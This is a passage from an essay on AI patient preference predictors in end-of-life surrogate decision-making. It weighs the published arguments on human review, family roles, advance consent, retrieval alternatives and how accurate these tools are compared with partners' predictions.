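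Human review reduces a predictor's value least when the patient has no surrogate. Mr T, the dying widower, has none, and his doctors have almost no personal knowledge of his wishes to weigh against a prediction. They can check the prognosis, ask whether the data fit a man like him, and act. The main danger of involving them is that they will follow their own opinion about whether his life is worth prolonging. But they could do that without a predictor too, and a prediction would at least give them something to compare their opinion with.

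### Where the balance lies

Riddle's objection therefore has force against some uses of the tool and very little against others. A hospital would waste most of its money if it bought a predictor mainly to save time and then required a full family meeting before anyone acted on the result, but not if it bought one to learn something about patients without relatives.

The reply shows that a worthwhile balance is possible, but not where it lies. The benefits also depend on different conditions. Quick decisions need few reviewers, while useful disagreement needs a surrogate who has time to talk. The word "equilibrium" is therefore misleading, because it suggests a single scale from human control to automation with one best point. An arrangement that suited Mr T would be a poor one for S, whose husband and parents each have evidence to offer and strong reasons to distrust each other's account.

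The balance that designers choose may also shift once hospitals start using the tool. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a mother in intensive care with respiratory failure and sepsis. She has been on a ventilator for almost a week, her kidneys are close to failing, and her children must soon decide about dialysis. Suppose they conclude that treatment is not benefiting her and that her condition does not fit the values they knew she held, but a P4 predicts that she would want to continue.

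The P4's designers would presumably say that the tool is only an aid and that its use is voluntary. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues anticipate this answer but still worry that the clinical team might feel bound by the prediction, because courts have given substituted judgment priority over best interests when it is available. They also think a tool that seems to give a direct, numerical answer to an agonising question may be psychologically hard to resist.

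This is almost the reverse of Riddle's worry. The children and doctors would still be formally in charge, and the tool would keep its speed and consistency, but only because nobody was really reviewing its prediction. In a footnote, Earp and colleagues quote an anonymous reviewer with a similar concern, who suspects that even an optional P4 could make surrogates feel obliged to use it, and that its influence would be hard to measure once it was widespread. Earp and colleagues agree that this is a risk, and would begin with small, controlled studies that collect data on, among other things, whether people feel pressure to defer to the tool.

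### Predictions as evidence of best interests

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictors to support best-interests decisions. The patient's wishes are only one consideration in these decisions, so a prediction is less likely to settle the matter by itself. They are responding to the objection that predictors rely inappropriately on impersonal information. Unlike many other objections, this one seems to apply however accurate the tool becomes. Weissglass and colleagues argue that predictors could be valuable even if an implausibly strong version of the objection were correct.

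Even if facts about other people could never be a proper guide to what S would have chosen, they could still help her doctors judge what would be good for her. Doctors already use facts about other patients in this way when they consult survival rates. If most people in similar circumstances say they would find months on a ventilator intolerable, that is some evidence that it would be bad for S too.

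Weissglass and colleagues expect predictors to make best-interests decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster. They think the gain could be considerable because such decisions are common in intensive care. They also describe this use as a "safe harbour", a relatively uncontroversial setting where developers could improve the tools enough to settle the open technical and empirical questions.

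The proposal gives people more to do than substituted judgment does. If the only question is what the patient would have chosen, a perfect prediction answers it, and reviewers only have to act on it. Under best interests, even with a perfect prediction, somebody must still weigh the patient's wishes against pain, prognosis and the life the patient is likely to have afterwards. Riddle's dilemma has less force here, because clinicians' judgment is already part of the standard and nobody proposes using the tool to remove it. The gains in speed and consistency should be smaller, since the prediction covers only one of the considerations. Accuracy is also harder to measure, because researchers can compare a predicted preference with what a person says they want but have no comparable way to check a judgment about someone's overall good.

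It may be hard to keep the prediction in this limited role. Once a hospital has an estimate of what the mother in intensive care would choose, someone may argue that her wishes are now known well enough for substituted judgment, which takes priority. The prediction would then decide the case. To prevent this, the hospital would have to say in advance that such a prediction can inform a judgment about her interests but cannot be treated as her choice.

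*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, five of whom said they would not use such a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Weissglass and colleagues could reply that the patient's likely preferences matter under that standard too, but these surrogates would need persuading.

Mr T may be the best candidate for such a tool. His doctors could treat its prediction as evidence of how he would regard a few more months with a tracheostomy, without having to decide whether a statistic can have the same authority as a surrogate. But using the tool for patients like him would be uncontroversial partly because no relative is there to object, so his doctors would have to look for its mistakes themselves.

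## The case for keeping relatives and clinicians at the centre

Mr T has no relatives, but S has a husband and two parents whom a predictor could displace. Many critics of the P4 think that what her family would do for her has a value beyond guessing her wishes correctly. The *American Journal of Bioethics* published fifteen responses to the 2024 proposal, and more followed elsewhere. Several of these responses argue that decisions for a patient should be made by people who knew or cared for that patient. In 2026 Earp and colleagues replied to every published criticism they knew of.

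### Knowing the patient's reasons

A prediction can be correct by chance. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, conclude that accuracy is not enough to respect an incapacitated patient. They think respect also requires understanding why the patient would want a treatment and applying that reasoning to the decision. People gain this understanding by sharing a life with someone and knowing their story. Suppose S's husband and a P4 both predict that she would refuse tube feeding. On Starke and Jox's view, only her husband could fully respect her autonomy, because he remembers what she said while her grandmother was dying and what frightened her about it, whereas the P4 has found a pattern in her messages.

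They also have a practical worry that, after fine-tuning, a language model might fall back on the opinions most common in its original training data while still writing in the patient's style. S's parents could recognise her favourite phrases and assume that the opinion was hers too. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that developers could solve by adjusting the fine-tuning, and say that only testing can show what works. Starke and Jox wanted someone to attempt such a test, and later helped to build the early P4-like prototype. Relatives can't run these tests, so developers would need to show beforehand that the model reproduces a patient's views and not just their writing style.

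Earp and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "understanding". In the first, which some theorists accept, a computer can understand a line of reasoning without being conscious. In the second, understanding is a felt grasp of how things fit together, which a P4 probably lacks. Earp and colleagues doubt that the tool needs either kind. Suppose a grandfather would want treatment withheld if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his full mental and emotional capacities. His family can respect that wish without knowing the reason for it. Earp and colleagues also suspect that surrogates often lack the understanding Starke and Jox describe, because surrogates' predictions are so often wrong.

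*When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares studies of surrogate accuracy to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers. The chapter argues that researchers preoccupied with matching answers have missed how surrogates really decide. A wife may know why her husband dreads hospitals and still guess wrongly what he would say about an imagined coma, so low accuracy doesn't prove that relatives fail to understand the patient. But this is also a problem for Starke and Jox. If understanding someone's reasons often fails to lead to the right treatment, a patient could be well understood and still spend months on a ventilator he would have refused.

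Understanding a patient matters most when their life has changed since they last wrote about it. In *Keeping the humans in the loop*, Cordeiro and Kirjanenko describe Stephan, a middle-aged immigrant with sepsis from a diabetic foot ulcer, whose confusion has severely reduced his capacity to decide. His doctor, Marta, is considering amputation and wonders whether to consult a P4 built from his emails and online posts. After his diabetes diagnosis seventeen years ago, Stephan wrote online that he would rather be dead than blind or immobile. Five years ago he stopped communicating online and began confiding in his support worker, Emily, who told him about advances in vision treatment and prosthetics. Two years ago he became a grandfather, which gave him new purpose and joy.

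A P4 trained on Stephan's posts might well predict that he would refuse the amputation, but its evidence would be at least five years old. Emily has more recent knowledge, including that he wrote the posts when he was newly diagnosed and frightened, before he had heard about modern prosthetics or met his granddaughter. She has this advantage because she was there, not because she is conscious. If somebody added what she knows to the P4's material, its prediction might change too. The case shows that Marta must talk to Emily, but leaves open whether Marta should also consult the P4.

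Another critic, Bishop, objects that predictors extend fixed data in a straight line and cannot allow for a spiritual insight or the influence of a family's love. Earp and colleagues give a similar reply, that relatives also rely on fixed memories of what the patient used to say and do. This is fair, although relatives can notice that their memories are out of date, as Emily would if someone showed her the old posts.

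Starke and Jox also argue that only another autonomous agent can fully respect someone's autonomy, because such respect is a form of recognition between persons. Software has no consciousness or free will, so it could not qualify however accurate it became. If they are right, Hubbard and Greenblum's proposal to give an algorithm sole authority fails. But an advance directive is not an agent either, and people respect the patient by reading it and acting on it. They could presumably do the same with a prediction.

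Doctors can often find out later whether an AI system was right about a diagnosis, but nobody will be able to check whether S wanted her feeding tube withdrawn, so whoever decides has to live with the uncertainty. Starke and Jox fear that relatives and doctors will let a machine decide to escape that uncertainty. Earp and colleagues agree that nobody can verify the answer, but say that the difficulty comes from incapacity itself and would remain whoever decided. Even a patient who recovers may no longer think as they did before the illness. Starke and Jox's fear is a good reason to insist that a particular person answers for the decision, but not to give that person less evidence.

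### The conversation in which a decision forms

In a family meeting, relatives and doctors learn from each other as well as guess what the patient would say. S's parents may arrive hoping that she will wake, and learn from the doctors how unlikely that is. Her husband may hear from her parents about a conversation she never mentioned to him. The family and the doctors may then agree on a plan that none of them had in mind at the start. According to Earp and colleagues, Herington and Kluger fear that a P4 would undermine this collaboration and the mutual understanding that shared decisions need. If a doctor opened the meeting by announcing a percentage from the P4, the relatives might never tell each other what they remember.

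Gutiérrez-Lafrentz and colleagues want to protect advance care planning, in which people who still have capacity discuss their future treatment with relatives and clinicians, and often record their wishes. They call these conversations "an irreplaceable human process" and want the P4 to encourage them. A P4 could do this by drafting an advance directive for the person to correct, perhaps with their family, as Ballantyne and Style suggest.

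How much a predictor could damage these conversations depends on what they are like now. The American Bar Foundation (2019) reports a study of more than 1,000 medical discussions about patients who could not decide for themselves. Families and clinicians rarely asked about or described the treatment preferences in the patient's advance directive, though the discussions may have been valuable in other ways. A prediction could prompt people to talk about the patient's wishes, but people who overlook a document the patient wrote may have just as little interest in a computer's estimate.

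Critics and supporters of the P4 also disagree about whether advance care planning works. Starke and Jox write that it has "amply proven its effectiveness". They say it makes substituted judgment more accurate and respects patients through personal encounters. Earp and colleagues cite a 2021 summary by Morrison, Meier and Arnold, which found no evidence that planning affects end-of-life decisions, makes care more likely to match patients' goals, or improves families' view of the care.

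Both could be partly right, because they have different outcomes in mind. Starke and Jox cite a 2024 meta-analysis of planning by patients and relatives together. Such a programme could help a daughter give the same answers as her father but still make no difference in hospital if nobody there asks her the right question. Even the first effect is uncertain, since the older studies that Shalowitz and colleagues pooled found no gain in accuracy from discussing wishes beforehand. The case for these conversations may have to rest on what they mean to the people who have them. That would be a good reason to protect them, but it would not show that a predictor is unnecessary for the many patients who never planned.

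Mertes worries that patients would be less open with their doctors if they knew they were being recorded to collect data for a P4. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors would record only with explicit consent, after discussing the purpose and risks, and that patients who disliked being recorded could supply other data. Consent does not remove the problem entirely, because a patient who has agreed to a recording may still choose her words more carefully. A hospital that values frank talk could leave these conversations out of the P4's data.

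More conversation with clinicians does not always comfort relatives. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes one intervention that improved surrogates' ratings of communication with clinicians but did not reduce their emotional burden. In another study, palliative care specialists met with the families of people with chronic critical illness to offer information and emotional support. The meetings did not reduce relatives' anxiety or depression, and may have increased symptoms of post-traumatic stress. These studies tested extra or improved communication, so they cannot show what would happen if a tool led hospitals to cut back on it.

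### When a prediction starts to feel binding

Suppose a P4 predicts that the mother in intensive care would want dialysis, but her children believe she would not. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues imagine the children struggling to see how Facebook posts from three years ago apply to an illness that nobody foresaw. The children have reason to doubt the prediction, because they may have seen her quality of life decline since then and they know that she liked to show her friends a happy face. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues fear that the family and doctors would still feel morally or even legally obliged to follow the prediction.

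This problem becomes more serious as the tool improves. A trusted tool would nearly always produce a prediction of what a patient would have chosen, so her relatives and doctors might rarely feel free to decide based on her best interests instead.

People are often bad at predicting how they will feel in poor health. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues give the example of someone whose posts consistently say that death would be better than life with a serious spinal cord injury. Many people with such injuries find their lives better than they had expected. An algorithm that predicted the person's stated preference perfectly would repeat the mistake, though its supporters might welcome the prediction because the patient's wishes are supposed to come first.

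Advance directives can contain the same mistake, but the patient at least approved them. If the children know something that suggests their mother would have adapted to a disability, or that she had stopped enjoying the life her posts described, they should be freer to depart from a prediction than from an instruction she signed.

According to Earp and colleagues, Rahimzadeh worries that relatives who disagree with the tool may struggle to speak up for their view and feel that they now have a greater "burden of proof". At present, S's husband and parents disagree on roughly equal terms. If a P4 predicted that she would want tube feeding continued, the relatives who disagreed would have to explain why the software was wrong, while those who agreed would have little more to do.

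Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to give reasons, because conflicts between families and clinicians are common and both sides are supposed to offer evidence for what they propose. They add that relatives who don't want to argue with a P4 can choose not to consider its output.

Not looking at the prediction works well when the family agrees. If S's husband wants to see it and her parents don't, somebody has to overrule one side, and once he has read it, the family cannot carry on as if it did not exist. Relatives who refuse to look might also seem to fear the result. The choice would be easier if the family knew that S had wanted a P4, because her parents could hardly complain that using it ignored her wishes.

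Relatives already have to give reasons, but they may find it easier to answer a doctor's questions than to dispute a percentage. Much of what they know is hard to document. Rzepiński and colleagues, three other critics of the P4, point out that people also convey their preferences through gestures and facial expressions. S's mother may have learned a great deal from her daughter's face on hospital visits but have no dated email as evidence. Some relatives would find it especially hard to question the software. BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) lists limited cognitive abilities and low health literacy among the barriers that surrogates can face.

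A hospital could reduce the burden by asking relatives to explain their view but not to prove it. If S's mother describes a particular visit and what her daughter did there, the doctors can ask questions and judge how informative her account is. Relatives with nothing specific to offer have a weaker case, and how far they should defer to the tool depends on how accurate it has been with similar patients.

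### Who might be left out

To find out what Stephan would want, Marta currently has to ask people who know him. A P4 would let her get an answer without speaking to any of them. She could then arrive at the family meeting with her mind made up and present her plan as Stephan's choice. Cordeiro and Kirjanenko argue, according to Earp and colleagues, that doctors who relied on a P4 and excluded the people close to a patient could become more paternalistic, deciding for themselves what is right for him. They want the conversation to include family members, close friends and support workers.

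A P4 could also help relatives challenge doctors, who know more medicine than most of them and have sat through many more of these meetings. If a family believes that the patient would want treatment to continue, they could cite a prediction that agreed. But if only Marta can run the tool and see the result, she could choose to mention the prediction only when it supports her. Some surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care.

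Involving more people also has drawbacks. A fixed legal ranking of relatives excludes Emily, although she may know more about Stephan's last five years than his family does. Marta can ask her for information without giving her any authority to decide, but Stephan may have told Emily things he did not want his relatives to hear. In S's case, each new friend who joined the discussion might support one side of the family and make the dispute worse.

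Some ethicists would stop asking relatives to predict the patient's choice. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* outlines a model in which the surrogate describes the patient's interests and values, and the doctors then recommend a treatment. Relatives remain central, but they only have to report what they know. The doctors have to work out which treatment fits those values, and their own opinions can influence the result. A P4 might be a useful check on them. If it predicted that Stephan would accept the amputation and Marta recommended against it, she would have to explain the difference to his family.

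Tretter and Samhammer (2023), in *For the sake of multifacetedness*, argue that AI preference predictors should not be for next of kin. As Earp and colleagues report the argument, these systems cannot capture the full variety of human personalities, or the many desires and goals that matter in a shared decision. S may have been cautious at work, reckless on holiday and devout with her grandmother, and a P4 built mainly from office emails would capture only her caution. Earp and colleagues reply that critics expect too much of relatives and too little of the tool, which could also learn from video and sound. Relatives too have a partial view, and S's husband and parents may disagree because they knew different sides of her.

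Keeping the prediction from relatives would spare them the pressure that worries Rahimzadeh. But if doctors could still see it, they would hold evidence about the patient that her family could not examine or correct, which would worsen the problem that Cordeiro and Kirjanenko describe. If a hospital uses a predictor at all, it should let relatives see the result if they want to.

### Whether people could disregard the tool

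Giving a prediction too much weight leads to Rahimzadeh's burden of proof, the binding predictions that Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues describe, and the paternalism that worries Cordeiro and Kirjanenko. Herington and Kluger's concern is largely of this kind too, since a prediction can inform a conversation as one more piece of evidence but undermines it when treated as a ready-made conclusion. Gutiérrez-Lafrentz and colleagues accept a tool that encourages planning, and Tretter and Samhammer object to its use by one group. None of these arguments requires a hospital to avoid predictors altogether, provided people there can treat the output as fallible.

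Starke and Jox think it unrealistic that surrogates would ever be "able and allowed" to disregard a P4 that proved more accurate than they are. "De facto, the P4 will decide, not the surrogate," they write. If they are right, a hospital cannot adopt an accurate predictor and give it only modest weight, so any objection to giving it too much weight is also an objection to using it at all.

Their claim applies only to a tool that outperforms surrogates. If a P4 and the surrogates were equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, each would be right in half of the cases where they disagreed. The computer's disagreement alone would then give a daughter no reason to give way. With a more accurate tool, disagreement would be better evidence that she was mistaken, and the pressure on her would be partly justified.

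Even if relatives and clinicians are allowed to disregard a prediction, they may not be able to. Courts and hospitals can give them permission by stating that a prediction has no authority of its own, but experiments are needed to find out how tired and frightened people respond to advice from a machine. The study that the American Bar Foundation reported gives some reason to doubt that people would always follow a P4. The families and clinicians in it rarely discussed preferences that patients had put in writing, so they might also have ignored a prediction, in which case the P4 would have done nothing for the patient.

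## The case for having patients settle the tool's role in advance

Relatives would find it easier to follow or disregard a prediction if they knew how much weight the patient had wanted it to have. Only the patient can tell them that, and only before losing capacity. A year before her cardiac arrest, S could have said whether a computer could read her emails, and whether its answer should outweigh her husband's. Some writers therefore think the patient's own involvement matters more than anyone else's.

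### Preferences about how others decide

Mainz objected to the PPP because, as Earp and colleagues summarise it, people may care how others identify their wishes and make decisions for them, as well as which treatment they get. Mainz calls these higher-order preferences, but "process preferences" is a plainer name for a patient's wishes about how, and by whom, decisions are made for them.

Suppose a PPP correctly predicts that a man would refuse dialysis, but he would have been appalled to learn that the hospital had worked this out from his age, religion and insurance status. A more accurate PPP would not help him, because he would have objected to the method even when its prediction was right. A P4 might be worse, since some people would mind a hospital reading their messages much more than being compared with their neighbours.

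Mainz's objection applies to relatives too. A woman might not want her estranged husband to decide for her, or might want to spare her children the decision, and a legal ranking of relatives does not reflect either wish. Other people would welcome a predictor. The objection is therefore a reason to find out what each patient wants, rather than a general reason to prefer relatives to software.

Process preferences can also conflict with treatment preferences. A mother may want her daughter to decide even if the daughter gets it wrong. The P4 is meant to estimate which preference mattered more to the patient, but it is a poor way to find out whether she would have accepted a P4. Somebody must first give it her emails, and she might have objected to exactly that, so it is much better to ask her while she can still decide.

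### What a person could settle beforehand

The P4's designers accept this, and would also let people say which kinds of information the tool may use. Someone could, for example, rule out social media posts from more than ten years ago because they no longer reflect who she is. In 2026 Earp and colleagues added that the first clinical uses should require explicit consent for each type of data, either from the patient or from someone authorised to act for them. They also point out that a P4 could run entirely on local computers, so nobody would have to send private emails to an outside company.

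A person who chooses the data can protect her privacy, and she also knows which material is misleading. Several critics of the P4 complain that people present an edited version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that people also do this in advance care planning, for example by stressing religious or family values and playing down their wish for personal freedom. Someone who chose her own data could leave out the posts she wrote to impress people. But she could also edit herself again by choosing only the emails that show the person she would like to be.

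The harder thing to settle is how much the prediction should count against the relatives' judgment. Shalowitz and colleagues' early suggestion was simply that people could state in a directive whether they preferred the predictor or a surrogate. A finer scale sounds attractive, but it is difficult to apply. Let *p* be the tool's probability that the patient would want the treatment, *q* the relative's own estimate of that probability, and *w* the weight, between 0 and 1, that the patient assigned to the tool. The doctors would treat if

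*wp* + (1 − *w*)*q* > 0.5.

Suppose (these figures are invented) that the patient gave the tool a weight of 0.3, the tool's probability is 0.9, and her son puts the chance at 0.4. The total is 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55, so the doctors treat. If they had asked the son for a yes or a no, he would have said no, *q* would have been 0, and the total would have been 0.27, so they would have withheld treatment even though his opinion was the same. If the tool also gave only a yes or a no, its weight of 0.3 would be too small to ever change the outcome.

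Few relatives think in probabilities, so an instruction in ordinary words would probably work better. S might have written that her husband should decide after looking at the prediction, and that the doctors should follow the prediction if he and her parents could not agree.

### Living wills with a predictor attached

In *Beyond presumed autonomy* (2025), the critical care doctors Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya proposed a way to build the patient's permission into the tool. They agree with Annoni that the P4, as its designers first described it, does not meaningfully respect autonomy. In their "P4-assisted living will", a person who still has capacity formally consents to the use of a P4, then confirms that the resulting living will (an advance directive) fits her values as they develop. Clinicians would later get guidance specific to her from a tool she had endorsed. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya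 contrast this with a complete and unchecked transfer of the patient's autonomy to a P4, which they call "AI paternalism".

The answers in such a document would differ in standing. Suppose S tries her P4 on thirty questions, corrects four of its answers and signs the result. Those thirty answers are now an advance directive, and the P4 was only a tool for writing it. If her doctors later ask the P4 a different question, they get a prediction that S authorised but never saw.

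Annoni might not accept this second kind of answer. According to Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Annoni requires the patient to have expressed the preference through a specific act of self-determination. Authorising the tool is such an act, but in doing so S decided only how others should find the answer. This is rather like appointing a proxy, whose decisions have authority because the patient chose the proxy, even if she never considered the treatment in question. An authorised prediction plausibly deserves more respect than one that a hospital made from her emails without asking her, but less than the thirty answers she checked.

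Checking also gives some evidence of how accurate the P4 is. While S is well, she can say whether the P4 is right about her, but once she loses capacity, nobody can tell. If she corrects four answers out of thirty, her husband has some idea how far to trust its later answers. He should allow for S having accepted some answers because they sounded reasonable. The test would be better if she answered the questions herself before seeing the P4's answers.

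Ballantyne and Style propose using a P4 to draft a person's advance directive, which would contain only answers the person has had the chance to correct. People would not have to start with a blank form, and Earp and colleagues think such drafting could lead more of them to complete directives and could improve what they write.

Funer and Hempeler describe a milder use, in which the prediction prompts the person to think. One proposed tool would tell a user what percentage of people similar to her would want resuscitation if the chance of surviving to leave hospital was above 30%. She can easily reply that she is not like those people. A fluent draft in her own style may be harder to challenge, and if she accepts it without reading it properly, a guess becomes her directive. Funer and Hempeler warn that such tools can nudge people towards particular choices, oversimplify the trade-offs, and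 produce invented information that patients and clinicians believe.

### Helping people decide without predicting

AI can also help people form and record their own wishes without predicting them. Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *PreCare*, describe an advance care planning website they designed in Taiwan with six professionals in the field. They first sat in on five group consultations, in which 18 patients made advance decisions, and interviewed 14 users of existing planning websites. A social worker told them about a patient who said nothing during the consultation and chose every available treatment. The patient's relatives were shocked, and their repeated questions revealed that the patient actually wanted to die with dignity. The patient then had to sign a new form.

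Existing websites would have accepted the first form, because they record people's answers without responding to them. PreCare has three assistants based on language models. The first interviews the user about her values and asks for more detail when an answer is thin. The second answers medical questions from material that physicians have checked. The third goes through the consequences of each option with her before she decides, including side effects, cost and the burden on her caregivers.

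Hsu and colleagues compared the site with and without its assistants, using 12 people aged 26 to 73 who tried both versions. Participants wrote an average of about 358 words with the assistants and 88 without, and 11 of the 12 preferred the version with assistants overall. They also rated it better for exploring their values, for the completeness of what they learned and for confidence in their decisions. One participant would probably have accepted all treatments, but refused them all after learning that resuscitation fails more often than it succeeds.

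These are encouraging results from a very small study. The participants rated their own knowledge, and nobody tested it. The study compared PreCare with a plainer website, not with the consultations it imitates, which involve a physician, a nurse and a social worker. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet run a randomised trial or tried the site in clinical settings, so it is unknown whether the recorded wishes would last or affect anyone's care. One participant felt hurried by the assistant and thought less before answering. Another lost confidence on realising how little they had understood. Hsu and colleagues treat this as a design flaw, but it may have been a sensible reaction.

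Funer and Hempeler would like to see more work of this kind. They give two reasons for preferring a patient's explicit instructions to even a very accurate prediction. The first is that instructions are direct evidence of what the patient wanted, whereas a prediction is indirect. The second, which they take from Buchanan and Brock, is that instructions are also acts, because a person who signs a directive makes a decision and authorises others to carry it out.

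They conclude that predictors should not become the main focus of innovation, and that work on them should not take away from efforts to help people plan. They accept that some patients will still leave no instructions, and that a predictor could be valuable for them.

### Whether a P4 adds anything to the patient's own words

Marchegiani goes further and argues that a P4 has no useful place even when instructions are missing. Her argument runs as follows.

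1. A P4 is supposed to be accurate, and to base its answer on beliefs and values that the patient expressed, rather than on statistics about other people.
2. Fine-tuning makes a model produce text that resembles the patient's writing. This is a guide to her treatment choices only if her writing contains something relevant to them.
3. Her digital record either contains relevant material or it does not.
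4. If it does, her relatives and doctors would do better to read that material. The P4 is unnecessary, and it is also worse than the original, because fine-tuning discards the date of a remark, the person she was talking to, and whether she was joking.
5. If it does not, the model falls back on patterns in its general training data. Even a correct answer then depends on what other people prefer, as a PPP's does, but it appears to be personal. The P4 is unhelpful and may mislead.

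She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier Alice had messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. The message and the thoughtful conversation around it are better evidence than a P4's summary. The P4 would still produce an answer even if Alice had never written anything relevant.

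Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence about a patient's wishes is the most realistic case. Alice, a hypothetical patient, belonged for most of her life to a church that regards withdrawing life support from paralysed people as a sin, and she often said she agreed. Lately she has told a friend she has doubts, but she repeats the old view to her family because she fears their judgment. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce the view that appears most often. Developers could train it more heavily on important sources, but that would not help here because both views come from recent private conversations.

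Her alternative is a "Patient Preference Retriever", which searches for what the patient actually said. The software splits the patient's record into passages and labels each with its date and source. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then rewrites the doctors' question as two opposite statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and its negation, and finds the passages closest in meaning to each. Relatives and clinicians read these passages word for word, in one list for treatment and one against, and decide what the passages show.

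A retriever seems clearly better than a P4 when the patient has left a few explicit statements, because it keeps each answer linked to its source in the patient's record. Earp and colleagues hope that a P4 could point to the email behind its prediction, but Marchegiani says there is currently no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular item in the record.

The software still interprets the evidence, though. In Marchegiani's sample of its output, Alice's registration as an organ donor appears as a sign that she might refuse life-sustaining treatment, and a remark that faith is a big part of who she is appears as a sign that she might want it. Neither conclusion follows from the evidence. The two search statements also differ by only a few words, so the software may sometimes put a passage in the wrong list. Relatives could correct such mistakes, but they would not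 know about relevant passages the search had missed.

The retriever also intrudes more on privacy, as Marchegiani acknowledges. It would show Alice's family the doubts she had deliberately hidden from them, along with her friend's side of the conversation. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first. Alice could also have settled the matter herself by saying who was allowed to read her messages.

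The third step is the weakest part of the argument. Often there is some evidence about what a patient would want, but none of it is decisive. S might have left hundreds of remarks about pain, independence, risk and her grandmother's last months, none of which settles the question alone. Someone has to combine them, and relatives may not do this especially well, given surrogates' record at predicting patients' choices. In a footnote, Marchegiani accepts that a P4's accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question. She adds that a P4 would probably have to do significantly better than the alternatives to make up for its lack of transparency.

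Marchegiani's argument is strongest against a P4 that the patient helps to build. If a patient is willing to answer a long questionnaire about treatments, Marchegiani would have relatives read the answers, or use the time to help the patient complete an advance directive. Supporters could reply that no questionnaire covers everything, and that a model might extend the patient's answers to a new situation. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the P4's designers, is working on a tool that learns from patients' choices in sample scenarios. Such a tool is worth having only if it extends those choices to new situations better than a relative who has read them.

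### How much later judgment this can save

Most people never give the instructions that these designs need. Funer and Hempeler list many obstacles, including long and complicated forms, lack of staff time, doctors who fear taking away hope, and patients who do not want to think about the subject. Software can simplify the forms, store them where hospitals will find them, and remind doctors to start the conversation, but it can do little about the taboo around death. A P4 that requires advance permission faces many of the same obstacles, and those who authorise one may largely be people who would have written a directive anyway.

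Giving permission to use the tool is quicker than writing a full set of instructions. A clinic could ask for it when a patient registers, although a box ticked in a waiting room is poor evidence of a considered wish. Clinics would do better to concentrate on patients who are likely to lose capacity soon. Someone could have asked Mr T about a tracheostomy, or about a predictor, when he learned that he had throat cancer and could still speak, but nobody had much reason to ask S, who was 26.

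If a patient never said anything about the tool's role, others have to choose a default. Surveys can show what most people would accept, but relying on them means guessing this patient's process preferences from facts about other people, which is a version of what Mainz objected to. Leaving the choice to relatives is also a guess about what the patient would have wanted, but it is probably safer when a P4 would need the patient's private messages, because nobody can undo that intrusion.

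Wishes change as well. If Stephan, the patient with the infected foot, had approved a P4's answers soon after his diabetes diagnosis, those answers would have carried more authority than his old posts but been just as out of date. Regular reviews would help, and a P4 could take in newer material between them. But that material might lead it to contradict an answer he had signed. Unless he had said otherwise, his doctors should treat the contradiction as a reason to talk to Emily and his family, and not let the software revise his instructions.

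If S had left a few sentences of clear instructions, her family would not have had to argue about whether to use a predictor, which of her messages it could read, or whether her husband's view counted for more than her parents'. Those are the questions that the people at her bedside have the least claim to decide for her.

Her doctors would still have to establish that she was in a persistent vegetative state and describe her condition correctly to the tool. They would have to consider whether a prediction based on what she wrote at 25 had missed something that happened since. Even if she had told them to follow the prediction, they would have to judge whether she meant that to include an answer that everyone who knew her found bizarre. She could have made this easier by saying who could override the prediction and for what reasons, but someone would still have to decide whether those reasons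 applied.

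## How accurately the tools and the surrogates predict

Anyone who writes rules for overriding a prediction needs to know how often such predictions are likely to be wrong. Hubbard and Greenblum expect a well-developed algorithm to predict better than relatives do, while Sharadin doubts that language models suit the task at all. Researchers have run a few tests, the largest of which compared a program's predictions with those of people's partners. Others were very small or used simulated patients.

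### A program compared with people's partners

The prototype that Starke and Jox helped to build provides the best evidence in the tools' favour. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. Their program predicted only whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. A simple version used only demographic facts, a clinical version used information that hospital records are likely to contain, and a personalised version used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were trained on survey data, so even the personalised version is closer to a detailed PPP than to a P4 that draws on someone's emails.

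Starke and colleagues evaluated the program by fivefold cross-validation, training it on four-fifths of the participants and testing it on the remaining fifth, then repeating this until every participant had been in a test group. The best accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. All three versions predicted people's answers better than their partners did. The comparison with partners is more informative than one with the 68% average from older studies of surrogates, which asked different people about different treatments.

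The program may be only modestly more accurate than always predicting the most popular answer. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) analysed 667 people from the 2019–2020 round of the Swiss survey, the only round that asked people about their partners' wishes. Of these people, 63.3% wanted CPR. If the proportion was similar among Starke and colleagues' participants, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time, and the program's information about individuals added about seven correct predictions per hundred people.

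The same rule, always guessing the most popular answer, would have predicted better than the partners did in a study by Meier and colleagues. The study asked about CPR, about forgoing life-prolonging measures when recovery of capacity is unlikely, and about accepting reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms. On average, people predicted 1.9 of their partner's three answers correctly. The most popular answers were given by 63.3%, 94.6% and 59.1% of respondents, so the rule would have averaged about 2.2. More than 80% of respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. They were more accurate than the rest, but Meier and colleagues still consider them overconfident.

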